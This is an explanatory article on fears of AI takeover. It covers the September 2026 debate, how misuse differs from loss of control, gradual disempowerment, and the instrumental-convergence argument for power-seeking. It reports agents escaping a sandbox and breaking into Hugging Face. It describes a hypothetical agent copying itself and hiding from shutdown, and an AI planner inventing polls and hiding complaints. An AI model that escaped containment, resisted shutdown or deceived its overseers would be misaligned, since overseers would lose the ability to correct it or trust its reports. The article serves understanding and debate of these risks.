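# Why some technologists fear that AI could rule over people, and whether they are mistaken

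## Who fears that AI could rule over people, and who says they are wrong

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems, rather than people, come to decide how people live, in a way that people cannot reverse. Mathematicians raised the possibility almost as soon as electronic computers existed. Today several of the most respected AI researchers, and the heads of some of the companies that build AI, treat it as a serious danger. Others with similar credentials say that the fear rests on a misunderstanding and that the problem with AI is what people do with it. The argument was mostly among specialists until September 2026, when it reached the general public.

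### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He had worked in AI research for about three years, mostly at OpenAI, the rival company that makes ChatGPT, and had spent about four months at Anthropic, Constantin reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Coxon expected systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He also wrote that AI developers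 "earnestly believe" their own technology might wipe out humanity by 2030. He insisted that this was "not a marketing stunt" in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026).

That summer, before Coxon's post, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents being tested had escaped their sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain them, and had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days before the post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the difficulty of keeping such systems in line with human wishes. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

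Several of Coxon's former colleagues publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees of AI companies tended to be more worried. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) highlighted that phrase in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. It deserves attention because Christiano was talking about who holds control, while most of the headlines were about death.

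Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down, though not to stop training models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and that this could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The break-in at Hugging Face had also persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within a year. He wanted each leading company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to doing at once. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and governments to seek some agreement with authoritarian states.

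Politicians were also divided. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a doom loop. When reporters asked President Donald Trump whether he had concerns about extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any," but he worried about losing the lead over China, as Constantin reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026).

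### Language models, training, agents and alignment

Almost everyone in this dispute is thinking of language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. It writes an answer, an essay or a page of computer code by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The calculation runs through a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that no programmer sets by hand.

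Training sets these numbers. In the first and longest stage, pretraining (Coxon's own speciality), the network receives an enormous amount of text. At each point the training software compares the network's prediction with the actual next word, and shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later stages score whole answers. In one of them, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training pushes the numbers towards whatever earns high ratings. In others a program scores the answers, for example by checking whether a piece of code works. Developers choose the text and the scoring, but they do not write the behaviour line by line, and they cannot tell by looking at the finished numbers how the model will act in a situation that did not come up in training.

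An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as running code or browsing the web. A language model writes commands, and ordinary software carries them out and returns the results as text for the model to continue from. This loop can repeat hundreds of times without a person reading any of it. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that today's models can operate computers, work with people and with each other, and carry out research projects. Agents matter here because software carries out their commands directly, whereas a person has to act on what a chatbot writes.

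Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, and a system that fails to match is misaligned. The way these systems are trained is one reason to expect difficulty. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for research on neural networks, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that a system that produces answers people like does not necessarily pursue the goals they meant it to have. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes that evening, at which Christiano, who helped to invent training on human ratings, also spoke. Both men called this kind of training a temporary band-aid. It teaches a model to score well, but nobody can yet guarantee that the model also comes to want what the people doing the scoring wanted, in whatever sense a model wants things.

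### From Turing to the 2023 Statement

The fear is much older than today's AI. In a talk in Manchester in 1951, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, suggested that machines that could think would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect them "to take control". He meant that the machines themselves would take control, rather than people using them. He did not explain why a machine would do so once it could. He seems to have thought that superior ability was enough, and much of the later argument has been an attempt to supply the missing explanation.

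Part of the fear comes from a 1960 article on automation in the journal *Science* by Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He worried about machines that have no goals of their own but carry out a purpose people gave them, faster than people can follow. By the time anyone sees that the purpose was wrong, it is too late to interfere. He compared this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. He advised that "we had better be quite sure" that the purpose people put into a machine is the one they really desire. This fear is harder to classify than Turing's, because people make the mistake without intending harm, and the danger comes from a machine they can no longer stop.

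The subject reached newspapers in 2014. In May of that year the physicist Stephen Hawking, writing with three other scientists, separated the two worries, saying that AI's short-term impact would depend on who controlled it and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". Hawking feared both, though the public mostly remembers his remark to the BBC that December that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, had meanwhile compared building AI to summoning a demon, an image of a machine with its own aims. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, sided with Musk in January 2015. Gates also feared the machines themselves, but he expected them to take over many jobs first, which could be a good thing if people managed it well, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later.

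The best-known document in the debate is the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published on 30 May 2023. The 22-word statement calls on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Hinton, Gates, Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio, who shares with Hinton much of the credit for modern neural networks.

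The Statement did not say how AI would cause extinction. Somebody who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it, and so could somebody who feared that humans would lose control of AI. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use and cyberattacks among the urgent risks and said that societies could deal with several risks at once. The Statement is therefore good evidence that many experts took the danger seriously in 2023, but it reveals little about what exactly they feared. Some critics focused on who had signed. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on the social harms of AI, objected to hearing about the agency of machines from the same people who had put billions of dollars into building them.

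### What the best-known worriers say in 2026

Hinton now describes both fears separately. In an interview reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), Hinton imagined an AI ordered to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method was to get rid of people, while a really smart one would see that whoever gave the order wanted a better world for people to live in. Hinton took only limited comfort from this, since present systems are not built around human well-being: "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them." To achieve it, they may adopt subgoals that nobody gave them, and one useful subgoal is to be in charge. Hinton thinks even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, simply because that is how to get things done. Hinton also fears the goals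 that a ruler such as Vladimir Putin might give an AI.

Bengio told the news agency AFP in mid-September that the central threat is the ability of agents to act on their own. BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) describes the stages of his worry: agents that can breach any company's digital defences, agents that persuade people to act in ways that suit the agent, and, in the longer run, AI that no longer needs people to get things done in the physical world. For Bengio, the destruction of humanity is one extreme of that range, but a banking system that stopped working would also be serious.

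Amodei lists the risks that developers could lose control of their AI systems and that people could use AI for cyberattacks or bioterrorism. He also includes serious economic disruption, which could happen even if AI systems did as they were told and nobody meant harm. He has always worried about what people might do with AI as well, though a reader who knows him only from the September headlines could easily miss this.

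Altman is the hardest to classify. In a blog post of February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity, and thought it more likely to cause disaster through indifference to people than through malice. He also signed the 2023 Statement. His tone in 2026 is different. In July, days after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, he declared that AI could now improve itself and called this "awesome for the world", as Zahn reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The following month he voiced a fear of people rather than machines. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) describes his concern that a handful of companies or individuals will end up controlling AI and that nobody else will have a say. As head of OpenAI,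 Altman could be one of those individuals.

It is less clear than it once was that Musk fears AI. In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), an interview from July, he expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and humans to no longer be in control in ten. He also predicted an "age of amazing abundance". According to NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade*, Musk sees some chance that AI wipes people out, but he expects a world that machines run and in which people live well.

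People who seem to agree may be predicting different things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "doom", the usual shorthand among insiders, can mean human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or humanity's loss of control over society. Only the last of these is a takeover in the strict sense. AI could help to kill people without ever ruling anyone, and people under its rule could be alive and comfortable. Much of what the public heard in September was about extinction, and not all of it applies to the question of who would be in charge.

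### The doubters

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio, and is the only one of the three who is not alarmed. He was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now heads a start-up, AMI Labs. He has "zero concerns" about the summer's incidents and says, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the sandboxes were leaky and that people had designed them badly.

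Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, has dismissed this fear for over a decade. In 2015 he compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone had set foot there. In September 2026 he called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" and accused the industry of stoking them to gain publicity and shape regulation. But Constantin (2026) points out in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that European lawmakers had already put both the engineering risks Ng takes seriously and the loss of control he dismisses into a single paragraph of a law.

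Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who taught at Berkeley and now works in Paris, also thinks that superintelligence belongs to science fiction. Jordan told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that society sometimes needs to talk about far-fetched things, but that such talk does harm when it dominates the discussion. Jordan blamed the break-in at Hugging Face on bad engineering, and said that chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get.

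The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI companies, rejected the idea that AI would kill everyone by 2030. But Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted him as a witness to what people inside the companies believe. He complained that talk of the end of the world had made it harder to deal with the damage AI already does.

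### What "misunderstanding" can mean

Between them, these critics accuse the worriers of four different errors, and a person might make one without making the others.

Some critics say these fears come from anthropomorphism, the attribution of human feelings, desires or motives to something that lacks them. In their view, people compete for rank and fear death, so they imagine that a clever machine must do the same. Jordan mocked those who saw OpenAI's agents as self-aware beings looking for a way to destroy humans. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued more soberly in 2018 that natural selection gave people their drive to dominate, and that an AI has no such history.

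Another criticism, separate from motives, is that people who fear AI overrate what it can do or how hard it would be to stop. Hinton describes a route to superintelligence in which many copies of one system pool what they learn, but Jordan finds none of the steps credible. LeCun's remark that the summer's incidents were "totally preventable" concerns how hard AI would be to stop. If better sandboxes would have contained the agents, then the agents are not especially hard to contain.

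LeCun also accuses those who worry about AI of blaming machines for what people do. In this view, if the agents followed instructions and people had built their containment badly, calling the AI "rogue" excuses the builders. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said something similar in September when he described the break-in at Hugging Face as the "responsibility of OpenAI management". Some people who make this argument still think the danger is very large, but want attention on whoever gives the orders.

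The remaining criticism is that companies have misled the public because they want their products to seem all-powerful, or would welcome rules too expensive for smaller rivals. Ng makes this criticism, and Jordan calls the industry's appeals for regulation "theater". Jensen Huang, who led the chip maker Nvidia at the time, supposed that AI leaders who spread such stories "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) takes its title from his remark.

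Someone can think an AI takeover is unlikely without making any of these charges. In a statement to a US Senate forum in December 2023, Ng complained that large companies hype fear to keep out new competitors. He also put the odds that AI would cause human extinction at roughly one in 10 million over a century. A person who understood the case for an AI takeover could still arrive at that estimate, without believing that anyone had misled the public.

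## How misuse differs from loss of control

LeCun blamed people for the break-in at Hugging Face, while Amodei saw it as a warning about the agents. They may disagree about the facts, or they may only be using words differently. Finding out which requires definitions that everyone would apply in the same way.

### The definitions

World leaders meeting at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023 asked for a shared scientific assessment of AI. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts worked on, divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use means intentionally using AI to cause harm, for example through fraud, cyberattacks or making a biological weapon. Malfunctions are failures to operate as the developer or user intended, and range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of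 control. Systemic risks come from the way AI changes society, for instance by taking over jobs or weakening people's ability to make their own decisions.

Misuse here means harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system that does what the person wants, which is close to malicious use. Suppose a thief tells an AI agent to empty one bank account, and the agent instead shuts down the bank's entire payment system. The theft would have been misuse, but the shutdown does not clearly fit the definition, because the thief did not order it and may not have wanted it.

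Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems come to run "outside of anyone's control" and nobody has a clear way to regain it. They define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which similarly refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". So loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people who built them or put them to work, and those people cannot correct or stop them.

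Not everyone uses the term so strictly. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes an AI policy practitioner who finds it "poorly defined to date". Part of the trouble is that people apply it both to an agent that deletes the wrong files and to the end of humanity. The research organisation Apollo Research tried to bring some order to this in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which grades events by how much damage they do and how hard they are to contain:

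- A deviation does some harm but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as when humanity dies out.

A deviation does not count as loss of control in the sense used here, because somebody can still stop the system. A bounded case counts for as long as it lasts. An AI takeover is loss of control on the largest scale, in which people can no longer take back the decisions about how they live. It differs slightly from the Playbook's top grade, since people could survive a takeover and even live well under it.

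### Two tests

Misuse usually differs from loss of control in whose aim the harm serves and whether the person responsible could still stop the system. In a clear case of misuse, the harm serves the aim of a person who could stop the system but does not want to. Loss of control is clear when nobody wanted the harm and the people who want to stop the system cannot.

The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misuse, in which the user is the adversary, from misalignment, in which the AI system is. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks. Under the paper's definition, a system "knowingly" causes harm if the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training, so that the system could in principle predict it. If the reason lies in outside circumstances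 that nobody told the system about, the paper calls the harm a mistake. These definitions don't assume that the system is conscious, but applying them requires somebody to examine the system or its training, which is hard to do.

Whether people can stop an AI system is easier to settle, because an engineer can try to shut it down and see what happens without first deciding whether a machine can want anything.

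### When a person wants the harm

A terrorist who asks an AI system for help with a biological weapon is misusing it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. If the system answers, the harm serves the terrorist's aim, and people still control the system. The terrorist can end the conversation at any time, and the company that runs the system can close the account. This remains misuse even if the virus spreads around the world and nobody can stop it, because people have then lost control of the virus and the AI system has only answered questions.

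The case is slightly different if the terrorist uses an open-weight model, one whose adjustable numbers anybody can download. The developer cannot recall such a model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. In a sense, the developer has lost control of it. But the terrorist still controls it, so the case does not meet the definition of loss of control from Bengio and colleagues, which requires that the AI be outside *anyone's* control.

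A person might also deliberately release an agent that nobody can recall. For example, someone might tell an agent to copy itself from server to server, earn money to pay for computing power, and hide from anybody who tries to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues discuss this under loss of control, even though a human started it. The motive could be malice or a belief that humans should have less control over AI. Some people may become so attached to an AI system that they want to free it for ethical reasons. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) likewise treats deliberate design as one way AI systems could come to resist human oversight.

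Both labels fit this case, but at different times. When the owner first sends the agent out, it is doing what the owner wants, so any harm it does is misuse. The case becomes one of loss of control once the owner, or the company that built the underlying model, wants to stop the agent and can't. Someone who says that people are the real problem would be right about how the case began, but that wouldn't help much in stopping the agent.

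A leader could seize power with the help of AI systems that obey every order. Until now, even a dictator has needed human soldiers and police, who can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that automated security forces would weaken this check, and that AI might also let a government predict unrest and suppress it before it put pressure on those in power. The leader's subjects might never be free again. This would still be misuse rather than an AI takeover, because the harm serves the leader's aim and the leader could stop it. Some people think that this kind of takeover, by people, is the greater danger.

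The case also exposes a gap in Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse as harm that the user intends *against the intent of the developer*. If the leader also owned the company that built the system, the seizure of power would not count as misuse. It would not count as misalignment either, because the system would be doing what its developer wanted. This is a reason to define misuse by the user's intent, regardless of the developer's.

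### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing mostly children. A United Nations mission put the death toll at 157 and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

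In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that drew on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the Trump administration, summarises the investigation, but its headline goes further than the findings. The investigators attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI.

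The Chinese news site Ifeng gives more detail from the American reporting in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). US intelligence had classed the site as military years before. Commercial satellite images later showed that its use had changed, with brightly coloured walls and a football pitch visible by 2018. An American analyst noticed this in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, relied too heavily on Palantir's battlefield intelligence platform, the Maven Smart System, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

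Much of this remains in dispute. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, also reports that Maven had recommended the site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon began its investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and had not published the results when Petraeus spoke.

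If the press accounts are right, the strike was neither misuse nor loss of control. The officers meant to destroy a military target, and nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone used AI intending to kill schoolchildren. People could also have called off the strike at any point before the launch, and no software prevented them from doing so. It is unclear whether Maven malfunctioned, because some officers thought it was supposed to detect outdated information, but Palantir did not.

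The case comes closest to what Shah and colleagues call a mistake, since the crucial fact was in a database that the targeting process did not use. They expected mistakes to cause severe harm less often than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering handles them fairly well. But they named military use as an exception, because the stakes are extreme and competition may push armed forces to use AI despite the risks.

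Having a human make the final decision may also be weaker evidence of control than it sounds. An officer who has no time to check a recommendation, and assumes the software already has, can stop the strike but has no reason to. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny. In Minab it would have affected one target among many. The next case is what might happen if the same habit spread through a whole society.

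### Institutions that hand over decisions one by one

Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active kind, AI systems behave in ways that defeat human oversight. In what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, people come to rely on AI so widely, for decisions and other important functions, that they no longer have much control themselves. Kulveit and colleagues make the fullest argument that this could happen. In their account, which they call gradual disempowerment, no AI system has to seek power or disobey an order.

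Kulveit and colleagues start from the ways people influence the economy, culture and the state. Some of these are deliberate, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. But institutions also serve people because they cannot function without them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. By the figures the paper cites, household spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour. These needs have never disappeared in a modern society, so it is easy to overlook how much people's influence depends on them.

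Suppose that AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most kinds of work. A company that keeps its human managers will lose business to one that does not, and a government that insists on human planners may fall behind a rival. As wages shrink, people have less money to spend and so less influence over what the economy produces. Governments draw more of their tax revenue from AI companies and less from citizens, so they have less reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can buy the loyalty of important groups and often give the rest of the population little say.

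Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed the problem and used politics to protect themselves, a fix in one area could do damage in another. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everybody an income, people would depend on the government for their living while the government no longer depended on them. Companies that profit from AI would also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

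In the milder version of the outcome, people are prosperous but decide very little. In the more extreme version, AI operations outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

The two tests give an unusual result here. The harm serves nobody's aim. Any manager could switch off any one of the systems, but the manager's company would then lose to its competitors, and nobody is in a position to switch off all of them. Although each system is under control and does as it is told, together they produce the same outcome as a takeover, because they determine how people live and people cannot reverse it.

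Researchers classify gradual loss of control in different ways. Shah and colleagues count it among structural risks, which are harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented by changing just one of them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it similarly, as unintentional and without a single defining event. It seems best described as a takeover in its result but not in how it happens.

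It is uncertain how likely this is. The argument rests on incentives and historical comparisons, since nobody has observed such a process from beginning to end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. A financial crash, a war or a political revolt against AI might interrupt it, and people would still have votes and money during much of that decline. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think people can still intervene, though they know of no concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

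### A ruler that means well

The remaining case is Hinton's benevolent superintelligence, which takes control because control helps it get things done. According to Ma, Hinton added that it would push people aside only where doing so was essential to its task.

Shah and colleagues describe a small version of this, which they call paternalism. An AI system helping to plan a city settles on a single layout as the best for every neighbourhood. It has the information to predict that most people would dislike the plan, but it calculates that they would agree if they knew better. So it invents polls showing public support, hides the complaints and persuades the planners to go ahead.

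This is loss of control because no person wanted the deception and the planners cannot correct a problem that the system has hidden from them. That is true even though the aim was a better city and a single honest survey might end the deception. If a superintelligence ran the world in the same way, and nobody could take the decisions back, that would be an AI takeover even if everybody were healthy and rich.

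People who agree to let AI run something keep control if they can change their minds. A town that votes to put AI in charge of its traffic lights, for example, has only delegated a task if it can vote to remove the AI. Some people might welcome a wise and permanent ruler of any kind, and Musk's forecast of abundance without human control suggests that he could live with one. They disagree with Hinton about how bad a takeover would be, but not about whether permanent rule by AI would be a takeover.

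### Accident and structure

Neither the Minab case nor gradual disempowerment can be explained simply by bad people or disobedient machines. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) recognized this difficulty early. At the time, most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Accidents meant harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that both labels drew attention to the last step in a chain of causes and away from the earlier ones.

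Their best example is a fatal crash in 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the emergency brake off. The engineers worried that a car that braked too often would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure and might have given in to it too.

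One possible way to recognise a structural risk is to imagine that the last person in the chain of events had been more careful or better-intentioned, and ask whether the danger would be much smaller. If not, the cause lies earlier in the chain. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. The harm may not involve an AI system directly. If AI made it possible to track a country's nuclear submarines, that country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. AI would have made nuclear war more likely, even though no AI system had failed and nobody had misused one.

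Talk of accidents and structures may excuse people too easily. This concern came up in a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. One commenter took the post's author to mean that much of the danger comes from events that nobody intends but that happen through negligence, which puts them somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper, replied that the word "accident" does not excuse anyone, since people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought the word "structural" did suggest that no particular person had done wrong.

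The two tests usefully leave open who is to blame. A company that tests a dangerous agent in a flimsy sandbox may be entirely responsible for what follows, because it should have taken more care beforehand, and still be unable to stop the agent once it is running. LeCun and Bessent may well be right to hold OpenAI's staff and managers responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, but that does not settle whether people could lose control of such agents.

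### Why the line matters in practice

Misuse and loss of control are worth distinguishing mainly because they call for different remedies. To prevent misuse, Shah and colleagues want to keep dangerous abilities from people who would abuse them. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious use, restrict the most capable models to vetted users, and guard against theft of the model. These measures are designed for cases where the threat is a person trying to get something out of the system.

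None of this would do much when an honest user's agent pursues the wrong goal. For that, Shah and colleagues propose changes to the system, including better ways for people to judge its work, often with the help of other AI systems, and training that makes it behave as intended even in unfamiliar situations. In case this fails, they would also limit what the AI can reach and monitor what it does, as a company would with an employee who might be a spy. Bengio and colleagues likewise stress the setting in which a system is used. Whatever their aims, an agent that can open accounts, move money and rent computing power has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks.

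A remedy for one danger can make the other worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) treat both dangers as potentially catastrophic and argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a user who wants to do harm. They think this conflict is avoidable in principle, and hope to avoid it through good governance, robust systems, and controls that still work when a system is misaligned. Some measures help against both dangers. Monitoring can catch a criminal user as well as a misaligned agent, and strong security makes it harder for a thief to steal a model and for the model to copy itself elsewhere.

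Structural risks need different remedies. Vetting Central Command's officers for bad intentions would not have connected the 2019 note to the main database, and Maven would still have used old information even if it had followed every instruction. For gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important decisions AI systems make, requiring human oversight of the critical ones, and taxing AI revenue to support people and human work. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more the limits cost, the more companies and countries will want to get around them.

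The same problem already exists in the armed forces. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, on weapons that select their own targets. Work knew such weapons could go badly wrong, but thought the United States would adopt them if its adversaries did and it was at a disadvantage "because they're operating at machine speed". Neither stricter checks on users nor a better-behaved AI system would remove that pressure, because it comes from what each side expects the other to do.

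## Why a machine with a goal might seek power

Turing left open why machines that were able to take control would do so. Ability alone is not a reason, so anyone who fears an active loss of control has to explain why software would work against the people who run it. The usual explanation is that the machine would have a goal, and power helps to achieve most goals. The machine would not have to hate anybody or enjoy ruling.

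### The argument in four steps

A short version of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies will build AI agents that are at least as good as people at making plans and carrying them out.
2. Some of these agents will have goals that differ from what people want, because high intelligence does not guarantee good goals and training cannot reliably supply them.
3. Whatever its goal, an agent will usually do better if it stays in operation and has more resources.
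4. People can switch agents off, and they hold most of the resources. So a capable agent with the wrong goal would tend to seek power over people.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes an artificial agent as a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. Having a goal in this sense does not require feelings. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else, as people seek money for what it buys.

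The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a longer version of the argument, to which he attached probabilities. Thorstad (2026) sets it out in six premises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Carlsmith adds that there will be strong incentives to build such agents, and that well-aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look good enough to use. He also adds that the agents' search for power will grow until humanity has none left, and that this would be a catastrophe. The short version concludes only that some agents would try to gain power over people, not that they would succeed.

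The first premise at least fairly describes what the companies are trying to build. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks at a time, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. In January 2026, he thought it could arrive in as little as one or two years, or take considerably longer. Jordan, who regards superintelligence as science fiction, would reject this premise.

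### Whether a clever machine would have good goals

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out what he called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If he is right, a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would not necessarily choose a sensible goal, as many people assume when they first hear the argument. The name refers to a graph with intelligence and goals on axes at right angles, where an agent could in principle sit at any point. Bostrom's standard example is a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and turns the Earth and everybody on it into paperclips.

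*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) connects this idea to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them. In his view, reason can tell a person how to get to Paris, but not whether to want to go. If Hume was right, a machine could keep getting better at reasoning without ever concluding that paperclips are not worth wanting.

The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that a brilliant machine could have terrible goals, which doesn't make such a machine likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses writers on AI risk of defending the possibility and then writing as if they had shown that such machines are likely.

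*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic, because it assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. In living things the two are linked, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs. This is a good account of animals, but it's less clear that it applies to a program whose developers choose what to reward. Chess programs, for example, all have the same goal but range from feeble to unbeatable. The paper has a stronger point about language models, which learn from human writing and may pick up human values from it. That would make bad goals less likely, but not impossible.

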